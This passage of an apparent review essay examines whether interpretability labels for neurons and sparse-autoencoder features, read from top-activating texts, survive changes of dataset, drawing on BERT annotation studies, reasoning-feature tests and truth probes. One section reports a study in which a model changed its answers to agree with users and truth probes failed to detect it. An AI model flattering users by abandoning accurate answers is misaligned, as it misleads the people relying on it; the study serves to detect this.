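A standard score can't detect the problem because it tests a description against only one feature's activations. McCann proposes a score based on pairs of similar features. A language model would receive one text that activates only the first feature and one that activates only the second, then use the first feature's description to tell them apart. If the description fit both features equally well, the model would do no better than guessing. McCann hasn't yet tried this on real descriptions.

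How much this matters for the argument depends on why two features share a label. Features in different layers may carry the same concept through the network, and then the shared label is accurate. But if two features activate on clearly different texts, the label "plural nouns" is too generic for at least one of them. McCann's figures don't separate these cases. They also come from a single collection in which many features cover closely related points of grammar, so the rate is probably lower in a more varied collection. The paper's counts for the two models add up to 747 features, and the removal of one duplicate doesn't explain the difference.

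### Counterexamples and interventions

Generating similar texts is a weak test, since the new texts are likely to contain whatever accompanied F in the old ones. A stricter test deliberately separates F from what usually accompanies it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* for features that supposedly respond to reasoning. Earlier studies had identified such features by comparing texts that reason step by step with texts that don't and picking the features whose activation differed most. But step-by-step reasoning also contains many phrases like "wait" and "let's break down", so a feature that responds only to those phrases would show the same difference.

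Ma and colleagues selected 100 candidate features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They found the tokens that most activated each feature, then inserted a few of those tokens into ordinary web text. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination, though some of those increases were small. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the features had large increases.

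For 248 of the features that didn't respond to inserted tokens, a language model proposed what each feature might be detecting and wrote texts to test the idea. Some texts contained the proposed pattern but no reasoning, and others paraphrased reasoning that had strongly activated the feature. For every feature, the researchers found texts without reasoning that activated it and paraphrased reasoning that didn't, so none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

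If a text activates the feature without containing any reasoning, something else is enough to activate it. Reasoning alone is not enough if the feature stays inactive on a paraphrase that keeps the reasoning. Together, these two kinds of counterexample are strong evidence against the claim that reasoning itself raises the activation, and neither could have been found by reading top-activating texts.

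Still, the standard is demanding. The language model had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and few descriptions of any feature would hold without exception under such a search. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected this way. Reasoning might be spread over many features, or a feature might respond partly to reasoning and partly to its usual phrases.

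They also give a mathematical reason to expect sparse autoencoders to pick up the companions. In their simplified model, the activation vector for a piece of reasoning has two parts:

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and g is a random vector spread over many other directions, because people can express the same reasoning in many ways. Training penalizes an autoencoder for every feature it activates. The cue contributes enough to justify one penalty, but g contributes only a little in each direction, so the penalty removes most of those contributions. The more directions g covers, the less of it remains. The model omits most of the autoencoder training process, so it explains how the problem could arise without establishing that it did.

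Researchers can intervene on the text by inserting words, paraphrasing or, as Geva and colleagues did, deleting tokens. They can also intervene on the network by changing an activation and watching the output. Ma and colleagues did this in a small experiment, amplifying three of the supposed reasoning features. Accuracy on two sets of difficult questions stayed the same or fell, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%. This is some evidence of how the features affect the model's answers, but it doesn't establish what raises their activation.

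Interventions on the network can also miss a neuron's contribution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often have several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Switching off a neuron that normally contributes may therefore change nothing, because another pathway compensates. Changing the text is a more direct test of whether F raises the activation.

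### A pattern as a first hypothesis

Researchers who read top-activating sentences can reply that they only meant a pattern to be a starting point. Na and colleagues used their lists to find candidate words to test. Ma and colleagues also recommend treating correlations as hypotheses. On this view, it still makes sense to collect patterns, and the failures above are reasons to test them.

This is a good defence of the method, and the results on sensitivity support it, since most well-described features responded to new texts. It doesn't justify studies that find a pattern and, without testing it further, report it as what the neuron has learned. Researchers who rely on this defence also need to test the pattern on other material. Oikarinen and colleagues say that the data used to evaluate a description should not overlap with the data used to write it, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend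 testing on several datasets.

However, testing can only confirm or reject hypotheses that someone has thought of, and a person reading the top-activating sentences may not think of the right one. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that most sentences involve several concepts, so a neuron's top sentences can share a concept unrelated to what the neuron encodes. They also describe a direction that combines ten concepts, in a dataset where each sentence expresses exactly one. The top ten sentences might each express a different concept, so an annotator would find no pattern and move on, even though all ten concepts raise the activation.

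## How many patterns one neuron yields across datasets

Neuron 221 is one striking example. To find out how typical it is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had people annotate many lists of sentences, some of which were unrelated to any neuron.

The sentences came from four datasets with 624,712 sentences in total. Three of these also supplied the sentences in neuron 221's lists: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages and the novels in BookCorpus. The fourth, QNLI, is a benchmark that pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia articles, and it contributed 203,736 sentences.

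### Neurons, random directions and random sentences

Two annotators read sets of ten sentences. Of these sets, 25 contained a neuron's top-activating sentences in one dataset, 33 contained the sentences that scored highest along a random direction, and 29 were random samples. The annotators knew which dataset each set came from, so they had no reason to record "questions" as a pattern in Quora, where every text is a question. They didn't know how the researchers had chosen the sentences, so they couldn't favour the neurons.

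| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Sets where both annotators found a pattern | Mean size of a pattern, in sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a neuron | 25 | 80% | 6.80 |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 6.89 |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 5.05 |

The percentages correspond to 20 neuron sets, 27 random-direction sets and 4 random sets. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the neuron sets and the random sets. The patterns in the neuron sets also cover many sentences. Even a property shared by a fifth of the dataset would appear in seven or more of ten random sentences less than 0.1% of the time. So the top-activating sentences resemble each other more than random sentences do.

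The 14% for random sentences is well below the 69% in the earlier illustration, which assumed that readers would recognise 100 properties and record any that appeared three times. These annotators evidently recognised fewer properties or ignored the weaker patterns. When a property with a frequency of 5% appears in at least three of ten sentences by chance, it appears in exactly three about nine times out of ten. The recorded patterns had a mean of five sentences, which suggests that the annotators mostly recorded properties that are common in the dataset, although the mean is imprecise with so few sets.

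But if there is a 14% chance that both annotators find a pattern in a random list, the chance that they do so in at least one of four lists is 1 − 0.86⁴, or about 45%. A single annotator would find patterns at least as often.

### Why random directions do as well as neurons

A random direction gives each of the 768 neurons an arbitrary weight and lies almost at right angles to every neuron's axis. The cosine of the angle between it and any given axis is typically about 1/√768 ≈ 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A random direction therefore doesn't approximate any single neuron, and there is no obvious reason for it to represent a concept of its own.

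The annotators found patterns in 80% of the neuron sets and 82% of the random-direction sets. Readers should therefore expect the top sentences along an arbitrary direction to have something in common, and finding a pattern is no reason to single out a neuron from the other directions in the same space. If the rate for random directions had been only 20%, that would have been good evidence that BERT arranges concepts along single neurons.

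Neurons and random directions may still differ. With samples this small, the annotators could have missed a true difference of about 20 percentage points in favor of either. The comparison also covers only whether the ten highest-activating sentences share a property. A neuron might track one concept closely over its whole activation range while a random direction tracks another only at the top, and both could show a pattern in seven of the ten sentences. Distinguishing these cases would require checking how well each pattern predicts activations on the rest of the dataset.

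Szegedy and colleagues had made the same comparison in image networks, with a similar result. They argued that inspecting units one at a time assumes that the units' axes are better than other directions for extracting meaning. Their results for handwritten digits don't support this assumption. They describe one unit as sensitive to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one, and one random direction as sensitive to an upper straight stroke or a lower round one. The two descriptions are equally specific, and each contains an "or", so each would count as two patterns under the test used to count three for neuron 221.

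They also cite research on word vectors, where the vectors are stable only up to a rotation. A rotation preserves every distance and angle between words but changes the individual coordinates, so a single coordinate is unlikely to have its own meaning. The argument applies less well to BERT, because each layer rescales the coordinates separately, so the axes are not fully interchangeable. Still, the annotators' results suggest that this makes little difference to how easily people find patterns.

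The evidence from images is weaker than the evidence from BERT. Szegedy and colleagues showed only a few examples and didn't compare them with random images, even though any ten handwritten digits share many strokes. Bolukbasi and colleagues added a control with random sentences, used annotators who didn't know the condition, and reported a count. Szegedy and colleagues did anticipate the problem with datasets, cautioning that this kind of analysis gives insight into a network only on a particular subset of inputs.

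### What an average of 2.5 means

The 80% figure counts a neuron's list as a success whenever it shows a pattern, even if the same neuron shows a different pattern in another dataset. To measure how much the patterns changed, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's annotations across the four datasets, grouped those with the same meaning by hand, and counted the groups. The average was 2.5 groups per neuron, on a scale from 1, meaning the same pattern in every dataset and therefore no illusion, to 4, meaning a different pattern in each.

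What a researcher would most like to know is how often a pattern from one dataset reappears in another. The average doesn't determine this, but it does limit it. Four datasets form six pairs. If every dataset gives a neuron exactly one pattern, the possible cases are these:

| Distinct patterns | How the four datasets divide | Pairs of datasets with the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four agree | 6 of 6 |
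| 2 | Three agree, one differs | 3 of 6 |
| 2 | Two agree on one pattern, two on another | 2 of 6 |
| 3 | Two agree, the others each differ | 1 of 6 |
| 4 | None agree | 0 of 6 |

An average of 2.5 patterns could come from neurons that all have two or three, or from a mix where half have one and half have four. Across all possible mixtures, between 25% and 50% of pairs have the same pattern. A researcher who found a pattern in one of these datasets therefore had at most an even chance of finding it in another.

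Some lists have several patterns, which can push a neuron's count above four. In a fifth of the neuron sets, though, at least one annotator found no pattern. If those lists add nothing to the count, the average neuron has patterns in only about 3.2 datasets, so 2.5 is closer to the maximum than it looks. But patterns that arise by chance add to the count without reflecting any change in what the neuron responds to.

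### The number and choice of datasets

The count also depends on how many datasets the researchers try. An additional dataset can add a pattern but can't take one away. Two invented neurons illustrate how much this matters. Neuron A has a fixed stock of three patterns, and each new dataset brings out one of them with equal probability. Neuron B has one general pattern that appears in five datasets out of eight, on average. In the other three it has a pattern that appears nowhere else. After n datasets, the expected numbers of distinct patterns are

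A: 3 × (1 − (2/3)ⁿ)

B: 3n/8 + 1 − (3/8)ⁿ

| Datasets | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 8.5 |

The two neurons are almost impossible to tell apart with four datasets, but with 20, neuron A has levelled off and neuron B is still gaining patterns. The average of 2.5 therefore counts the patterns found per neuron in four datasets and is not an estimate of how many concepts a neuron responds to. The experiment doesn't show whether a fifth dataset would raise the average.

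The average number of patterns per neuron also depends on the choice of datasets. Quora and QNLI both contain questions, and QNLI and the Wikipedia dataset both contain text from Wikipedia, so some agreement between them is to be expected. The average would probably have been higher with novels, program code, tweets and court judgments, and lower with four samples of Wikipedia.

### The grain of the labels

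The number of patterns also depends on how much two labels must have in common to count as the same pattern, even when the sentences and activations stay the same. For neuron 221, the labels "songs", "dates" and "handling objects" give three patterns. The label "contains a proper name" fits every sentence that the paper prints for this neuron, so using it gives one pattern. Separating songs from quoted titles, and historical events from sentences that open with a date, gives five.

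Under the rule of semantic equivalence, "songs" and "dates" can't be counted as one pattern, because they don't mean the same thing. But the rule does this by keeping labels narrow, which makes high counts more likely. An annotator who writes "music" for one dataset and "concert reviews" for another may have seen the same tendency twice.

A researcher could settle whether the proper names are a real pattern by comparing how often names appear in each dataset with how often they appear in the neuron's list from that dataset. If names were clearly overrepresented in every list, the broad label would be worth taking seriously, and this neuron would be a much weaker example of the illusion. If they were overrepresented only in the list from the novels, the label would be a coincidence, like those found in any nine sentences.

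A baseline would make the average easier to interpret, however broadly or narrowly the patterns are defined. One could take four lists, each from a different dataset and a different neuron, and group their labels by the same rule. If these mismatched lists also averaged 2.5 patterns, a neuron's own lists would have no more in common than unrelated ones. If they averaged 3.8, neurons would be considerably more consistent across datasets than the word "illusion" suggests.

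### How many neurons the average covers

Counting a neuron's patterns across four datasets requires a list of its top-activating sentences from each one. Vijayakumar describes such a design, in which the target neurons stay the same and the dataset changes. The paper's breakdown of the annotated sets doesn't quite fit that description. It gives 5, 8, 6 and 6 neuron sets for the four datasets, 25 in total, but the four numbers would be equal if the same neurons had appeared in every dataset.

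The 25 sets could come from as few as 8 neurons or as many as 25, and at most five neurons can have a set in all four datasets. Five neurons can't average exactly 2.5 patterns if each has a whole number, because the total would have to be 12.5. An average of 2.5 is possible if the researchers averaged the two annotators' counts. The average may also include neurons with lists from only two or three datasets, which could reach a count of 4 only if a list had more than one pattern.

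The annotators may also have read more lists than the breakdown includes. Two people reading 87 sets would produce 174 readings, but the paper reports 204 annotations. Extra lists would explain the difference, and so would lists for which an annotator wrote down more than one pattern. Whichever explanation is right, the average describes the final layer of one model and may rest on very few neurons. It is much better evidence that patterns often change between datasets than it is for the specific value of 2.5.

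### More patterns within a single dataset

Geva and colleagues found 3.6 patterns per key in feed-forward units. This is higher than the number of patterns per neuron across datasets, but it measures a different quantity, because all of their prefixes came from one dataset and they counted the properties that recur within a single list. Both patterns of the "press" key, for example, come from the same 25 prefixes.

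The two counts can vary independently. A neuron with one pattern in each of four datasets has a count of 1 within each dataset, but its count across datasets is 1 if the patterns are all the same and 4 if they are all different. Conversely, a key could have the same four patterns in Wikipedia, novels and Quora questions, and then there would be no illusion. If the keys had 3.6 patterns in each of four datasets, the total number of distinct patterns per key could range from 3.6, if all of them recurred, to 14.4, if none did.

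The procedures also differ in ways that affect the numbers. The students' longer lists made the threshold of three easier to reach, and nobody had to decide whether labels from different datasets matched. Geva and colleagues justify the threshold by arguing that a pattern would be unlikely to appear in three prefixes if the sentences were random, but they didn't test this by giving the students random lists. In the BERT study, both annotators found a pattern in 14% of random lists, which were less than half as long as the students' lists. Some of the 3.6 patterns may therefore be due to chance, especially those found in the fewest prefixes.

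### Evidence from later models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the annotation experiment on a later model. In the closest work since, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied whether sparse autoencoder features keep their scores when the texts change. They used two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. The texts came from the Pile (a mixed collection and their main corpus), the web collection C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code. A language model described each feature, and a language model also scored the descriptions.

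To measure stability, they divided the variation in scores into two parts:

ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features)

ICC stands for intraclass correlation coefficient. The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes between conditions. If every feature kept its score on all four corpora, the ICC would be 1. A value near 0 means that a feature's score on one corpus barely predicts its score on another. Van der Ben and colleagues treat anything below 0.5 as poor.

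One of their scores, called detection, measures how well a model can use the description to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. Across corpora, its ICC was 0.15 for Pythia and 0.41 for Apertus. For simulation, in which a model predicts the activation at every token, the ICCs were 0.03 and 0.16. Yet the average detection score over all of Pythia's features varied only between 0.655 and 0.688. Similarly, most lists in the BERT study showed a pattern, but the pattern for a given neuron often changed across datasets.

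Low agreement between corpora does not necessarily mean the scores are faulty. As van der Ben and colleagues point out, a feature may be specific to one kind of text, and a feature for program code should score badly on Wikipedia. That explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4, which they regard as similar general web text, yet the ten features with the best simulation scores on one corpus overlapped with the ten best on the other no more than expected by chance. Two random sets of ten from about 250 features would share fewer than one on average, so this result rules out a large overlap but not a modest one.

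Scores were also unstable when the researchers drew different examples from the same corpus. The ICC for detection was 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus. The BERT result may partly reflect this instability, because its four datasets contain different samples of sentences as well as different kinds of text. One way to check would be to split the Quora questions in half at random and annotate each neuron's top ten in both halves. If the halves often gave different patterns, some of the variation behind the 2.5 would come from sampling rather than the kind of text.

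The comparison between the two studies is limited because van der Ben and colleagues measured the scores of descriptions, not the number of distinct patterns. The descriptions stayed much alike by automatic measures of similarity, even when their scores changed a lot. Those measures may rate loosely related descriptions as similar, so the finding doesn't establish that the features kept the same pattern, but it isn't evidence that the patterns changed either. A replication would need people, or a model, to compare the descriptions dataset by dataset.

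## Why the pattern changes with the dataset

Neuron 221 is the same coordinate of the same vector in every dataset, so the change from songs to dates to objects must come from the sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace it to two causes. One is the geometry of BERT's embedding space, the space of its sentence vectors. The other is that common text collections contain only narrow slices of the sentences possible in English.

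### Separate regions for separate datasets

Bolukbasi and colleagues plotted their sentence vectors with UMAP, which compresses points into two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. The datasets occupied separate regions of the plot, but UMAP can exaggerate gaps. Stronger evidence comes from a linear classifier they also trained, which fits a direction w and a cut-off t so that x · w is above t for sentence vectors x from one dataset and below t for those from another. The classifier separated the datasets, so the separation exists in the original space too.

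*Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports a similar result for 10,000 sentences from five domains. A clustering algorithm grouped the sentences by their vectors without being told their domains. For the best models, the clusters matched the domains with 88% accuracy with five clusters and 90% with 15. Models trained to guess hidden words, as BERT was, did better than models that read only from left to right. The vectors were averages over all of a sentence's tokens rather than CLS vectors, but the result suggests that the kind of text accounts for much of the variation between sentence vectors.

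Bolukbasi and colleagues also compared how strongly the top sentences from different datasets activate the same neuron. The top-ten activation ranges of two datasets overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top-ten sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more than every top-ten sentence from the other. For example, a neuron's ten highest activations might run from 0.71 to 0.78 in Quora and from 0.83 to 0.90 in Wikipedia. If someone merged these two datasets, the top ten would all come from Wikipedia, and the pattern in Quora's top sentences would disappear.

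For those 62%, the neuron may simply respond most to one kind of sentence that only one dataset contains, and the list from the other dataset may consist of weaker matches. This explanation is less plausible where the ranges overlap, because both lists then contain sentences with similar activations.

A larger sample of the same kind of text can also change the pattern. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) examines a feed-forward unit in the smallest Pythia model that responds to many unrelated word sequences, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". The researchers first used 300 million tokens from the test portion of the Pile. When they used 10 billion tokens from the training portion, 16 of the unit's top 20 examples were German words starting with "Schönhe". The second sample was more than 30 times larger, so it probably contained many more instances of rare words, and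 a rare word that activates the unit strongly enough can fill most of the list.

### A two-dimensional example

This invented example uses just two neurons to show how separate regions produce the illusion. The first coordinate separates dataset A, a collection of questions, from dataset B, a collection of encyclopedia passages. The second coordinate is the neuron someone wants to interpret. Each row gives the centre of a tight cluster of sentences.

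| Dataset | Cluster | Position | Activation of the neuron | Dot product with (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Questions about songs | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| A | Questions about cooking | (−0.7, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| A | Questions about programming | (−0.4, −0.5) | −0.5 | −0.16 |
| B | Dated events | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.34 |
| B | Animal species | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.2 | −0.26 |
| B | Villages | (0.4, −0.6) | −0.6 | −0.72 |

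The neuron's top-activating sentences are all about songs in dataset A and all report dated events in dataset B. Both clusters have an activation of 0.8, so activation strength gives no reason to call either pattern the real one. The song questions are closer to the cooking questions (a distance of 0.71) than to the dated events (1.1). The neuron's activation doesn't depend on the first coordinate, where the songs and dated events differ.

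The last column uses a direction that combines both coordinates. The song questions rank first along this direction by a wide margin, even with the datasets merged. So this toy model has a direction that singles out songs, but it isn't the neuron's axis.

Dataset A is misleading because it has only one kind of sentence with a second coordinate of 0.8. If a third dataset contained many kinds of sentences with that second coordinate, and their first coordinates were spread between −0.6 and 0.5, its top-activating sentences would show no pattern, and a reader wouldn't conclude that the neuron detects songs.

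With 768 dimensions, sentences with the same activation can differ even more. If all coordinates varied equally and independently, each would account for 1/768, or about 0.13%, of the average squared distance between two sentences. Two sentences with identical activations on a neuron would then be only about 0.13% closer, by that measure, than two random sentences. Real coordinates don't vary equally or independently, so a neuron may carry more information than this, but one coordinate still doesn't determine the other 767.

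A list of top-activating sentences from a single dataset still looks coherent, because the cluster of sentences that extends furthest along a direction, whether a neuron's axis or a random one, can fill most of the top ten.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish concepts by how far each one follows a direction. The explanation above, on its own, would rule out any neuron's pattern carrying over from one dataset to another, but they don't make that claim.

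A global concept becomes more frequent along a direction in every dataset. Music would be a global concept for a neuron if sentences about music became steadily more common as its activation rose, whether they came from Quora questions, encyclopedia passages or novels. A dataset-level concept does so in only one dataset. Neuron 221 might track music in Quora and have nothing to do with music in novels. A local concept exists only as a cluster of texts and doesn't become steadily more frequent along any direction. Passages about school districts might fill a neuron's top ten because their cluster happens to lie furthest along the neuron's direction, even though sentences with slightly lower activations are no more about schools than average.

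The table shows invented percentages of sentences about music in each fifth of a neuron's activation range, from lowest to highest.

| Case | Dataset | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Quora | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Global | Novels | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Dataset-level | Quora | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Dataset-level | Novels | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
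| Local | Quora | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6.0 |

The Quora list alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because music is most common at the top in all three. Looking at the whole activation range helps to identify the local case, and a second dataset helps to distinguish the global case from the dataset-level one. Even in the global case, the top ten from novels might show another pattern, because music is much rarer in novels than in Quora. A changed pattern therefore doesn't prove that the first concept was limited to one dataset.

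A direction can also be global for more than one concept. Concept purity describes whether a direction tracks a single concept or a combination. A neuron whose activation rises with both music and military history in every dataset would be global for both concepts but not pure. Its top ten sentences might all be about music in one dataset and all about battles in another, depending on which topic the dataset has more of. So the illusion can arise even from directions that behave the same way in every dataset.

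### Tokens that become steadily more common

Labelling every sentence by concept would take a lot of work, so Bolukbasi and colleagues used tokens as a stand-in for concepts. They divided a neuron's activation range into fifths and checked how often a given token appeared in each. A neuron–token pair is monotonic if the token's frequency only rises or only falls across all five parts.

Five different frequencies can occur in 5! = 120 orders, of which one always rises and one always falls. By chance, a pair is therefore monotonic in one dataset with probability

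2 / 120 ≈ 1.7%

The actual figure was 23% to 30%, depending on the dataset. Within a dataset, tokens follow single neurons far more often than they would by chance, so the neurons do carry information about the text.

In all four datasets together, 1.9% of pairs were monotonic. That looks like the 1.7% chance rate, but the chance rate is for one dataset. The relevant comparison is how often pairs would be monotonic in all four if their behaviour in one dataset had no bearing on the others. With a rate of 26.5%, the middle of the observed range, this would be

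0.265⁴ ≈ 0.5%

The observed share is almost four times as high, so Bolukbasi and colleagues' data suggest that some directions are global, at least for some tokens.

The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally likely to be monotonic, which is doubtful. Common tokens have less noisy frequencies than rare ones and may form a clean trend more often. Suppose half of the pairs had a 50% chance of being monotonic in each dataset and the other half had a 3% chance. The average would still be 26.5%, but about 3% of pairs would be monotonic in all four datasets without any connection between them. This problem is much smaller if the trend must also go the same way each time. Four independent trends agree in direction only one time in eight, which reduces the 3% to about 0.4%, well below 1.9%. Trends that agree in direction are therefore much stronger evidence for global directions.

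Global behaviour is also rare. Only about 6% to 8% of the pairs that are monotonic in one dataset are monotonic in all four. If "song" becomes more frequent as a neuron's activation rises in Quora, the trend will probably fail in at least one of the other datasets. A token is only a rough proxy for a concept, and a trend in "the" or a question mark may reflect only sentence length or form.

### How close the sentences are

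Local concepts need a different test. If a pattern comes from a cluster, its sentences should be close together in the whole space and not just along the neuron's axis. A locality score measures this. One simple way to write such a score, for a group S of top-activating sentences that share a pattern and a group R of other sentences for comparison, is

locality = (mean similarity within S) − (mean similarity between S and R)

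Similarity could be the cosine of the angle between two sentence vectors. If sentences in S have a mean similarity of 0.90 to each other and 0.86 to those in R, the score is 0.04. A score of 0 would mean that sentences with the pattern are, on average, no closer to each other than to the rest.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found a locality of 0.026 on their own scale, against a comparison value of 0.010. A difference this large would be very unlikely if there were no real one (p = 0.0004). The result supports the idea that patterns often come from clusters. The effect was weaker when they looked within QNLI or Wikipedia alone, so the overall result may not hold for each kind of text.

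Bolukbasi and colleagues caution that the locality score can't always tell local concepts from global ones. If music became more frequent along a direction in every dataset, the sentences furthest along it would all be about music, and BERT would probably place them near each other for that reason. They would get a high locality score even though the concept is global. A cluster can also be so loose that its score is low. High locality is some evidence that an annotator is looking at a cluster, but the annotator still needs the concept's frequencies along the rest of the axis to decide whether the direction means anything.

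### General and specific directions in the same model

The same question comes up in recent research on truth in language models. Researchers train a probe, a linear classifier on a model's activations, to separate true statements from false ones, then test it on other kinds of statements. Some probes still work on the new statements and others don't, so people disagree about whether models have one direction for truth or several.

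Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both. They tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and facts within fictional worlds. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the others. But the probes almost completely failed to detect when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. They also failed when the prompt had asked for lies, which made false statements the expected ones.

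A single probe trained on all of the material together did well everywhere, so there was a general truth direction that training on one kind of statement hadn't found. The earlier failure alone would have made truth look like several separate dataset-level concepts. Ying and colleagues then removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. These worked for the kind of statement they were trained on and fell towards chance on the others, so specific directions existed as well.

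A change in a BERT neuron's pattern between datasets is therefore not evidence that the model lacks a global direction for either pattern. Such a direction might combine many neurons, as (−0.6, 0.8) does in the two-dimensional example. The comparison with a trained probe is limited, because training can select the best direction for the probe, while a neuron's axis is fixed in advance.

The study also contains a formula that helps to explain dataset-level concepts. For two directions a and b, it measures

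cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each coordinate varies and which ones vary together. The result is the correlation between the sentences' positions along a and their positions along b. This correlation almost perfectly predicted how well a probe would carry over to other data (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine between the two directions was a much worse predictor (R² = 0.56).

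Suppose that music follows coordinate 1 in every dataset and that someone is reading neuron 2. The two axes are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. But if both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9 in Quora, the formula gives 0.9, and neuron 2 tracks music there almost as well as neuron 1 does. If the covariance is 0 in novels, the formula gives 0, and neuron 2 does not track music there. Music is therefore global along neuron 1's axis but dataset-level along neuron 2's. An annotator who reads only the Quora list for neuron 2 can't tell which kind of pattern it is.

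Even general directions have limits. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the truth direction depended on the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt. Probes could do no better than chance when judging a statement required counting over a list of more than two items, even within a familiar subject. Calling a concept "global" can therefore only mean that it has held in every dataset tested so far.

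### Neurons that may be more consistent

The four datasets could also exaggerate the problem, if the neurons that researchers care about are more specialised than those in the BERT study. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, make this argument for next-token neurons. These are feed-forward units whose outgoing weights closely match the vector of one token, so that a high activation helps the model to predict that token. To find them, Neo and colleagues computed a score for every unit i:

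sᵢ = the highest value of (outgoing weights of i) · (vector of token t), over all tokens t

This calculation uses only the model's weights, so changing the dataset can't change which token a neuron is matched with. The researchers expect such a neuron to predict its token whatever the context. They also drew their 10,000 prompts from the Pile because it covers many kinds of text. Of 50 sets of top prompts they studied, none came from a single one of the Pile's component datasets, four came from two, and most came from three to five.

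This is a reasonable defence, but a set with 19 prompts from one component and one from another would still count as coming from two components. A mixed set also doesn't show that each component would give the same pattern on its own. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations only in one kind of text.

One of their examples shows how a stable function could still produce different patterns. A neuron in GPT-2 Large that helps to predict "number" activates both in phrases like "peaked at number one" and before "number" in phrases like "passport number". Someone who read its top prompts from music articles would probably label it "chart positions", while someone who read its top prompts from government forms might label it "identification". The neuron's effect on the next word would be the same in both. For neurons like this,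 looking at the output is a good way to find what the lists of top prompts have in common.

Dai and colleagues linked certain feed-forward units in BERT, which they called knowledge neurons, to particular facts, such as Baku being the capital of Azerbaijan. In a forum discussion of their paper, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, one commenter contrasted these tidy results with the illusion and suggested that knowledge neurons may be more specialised than average, or that the difference may have other explanations, including the choice of dataset. The choice of layer seemed less likely to matter, because Bolukbasi and colleagues had seen similar results in quick looks at layers 2 and 7.

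The commenter gave the dataset explanation too little weight. Another participant pointed out that the prompts came from a pool of 20 that all mentioned both Azerbaijan and Baku. The ones that most activated the neuron also contained the word "capital". This is a very narrow probing dataset, and almost any neuron chosen for its response to those three words would respond less when one was missing. The result is compatible with a neuron dedicated to the fact, but it doesn't show how the neuron behaves on texts about anything else.

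There is better evidence for neurons that are specific to a whole domain. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* identifies feed-forward neurons in Pythia models that activate almost only in French text, Go code or US patents. One neuron activates on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. When the researchers fixed such a neuron at zero, the model got worse at predicting text in that domain and hardly changed elsewhere. Removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

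A researcher can't tell that a neuron detects French from a dataset that contains no French. If such a neuron also activates on French names in other languages, its top sentences in a collection of English news might all mention French politicians. The label "French politics" would be an illusion in the sense that it fails on other datasets, though the neuron's behaviour would be quite simple. A researcher could check this by comparing activations, which should be higher on French text than on English sentences with French names.

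*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* warns that it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron has only one meaning. Rare responses won't appear in random samples or averages, so researchers have to look for them in text where the concept should be absent. *Position* (2026), which calls for a science of how models learn, similarly proposes that an interpretation should predict behaviour on new kinds of data that keep the supposed mechanism and remove the alternatives. A suitable test for neuron 221 would use Wikipedia passages that are about songs but don't open with a date. If the neuron tracks songs, these should activate it more than other Wikipedia passages without an opening date, even if none reach the top ten.

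### Readings over a declared population

If every reading depends on the texts, a researcher can also specify the texts as part of the claim. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, treats a neuron's response to a concept as a distribution of activations over a population of inputs. Wilam argues that researchers should declare this population because they choose it. On this view, the Quora list for neuron 221 is a result about Quora questions, and a different result for novels doesn't contradict it.

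Wilam applied the idea to Python code and the feed-forward units of the model OpenCoder-1.5B. For each element of the language, such as a "for" loop, a program generates three sets of prompts. Set A contains real loops. Set B contains the word "for" in another role, such as inside a comment or a string. Set C is ordinary code. The program varies the names, length, nesting and neighbouring code at rates measured in 253,398 Python files, and records every choice.

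An activation x is first converted to z = (x − μ₀)/σ₀, where μ₀ and σ₀ are the neuron's mean and spread on ordinary code at the same kind of position. The neuron's entry in the profile is then

(mean z over set A) − (mean z over set B)

An entry of 2 means that the neuron's response to a loop exceeds its response to the word alone by twice its ordinary spread. The entries for all 147,456 neurons make up the loop's calibrated concept profile.

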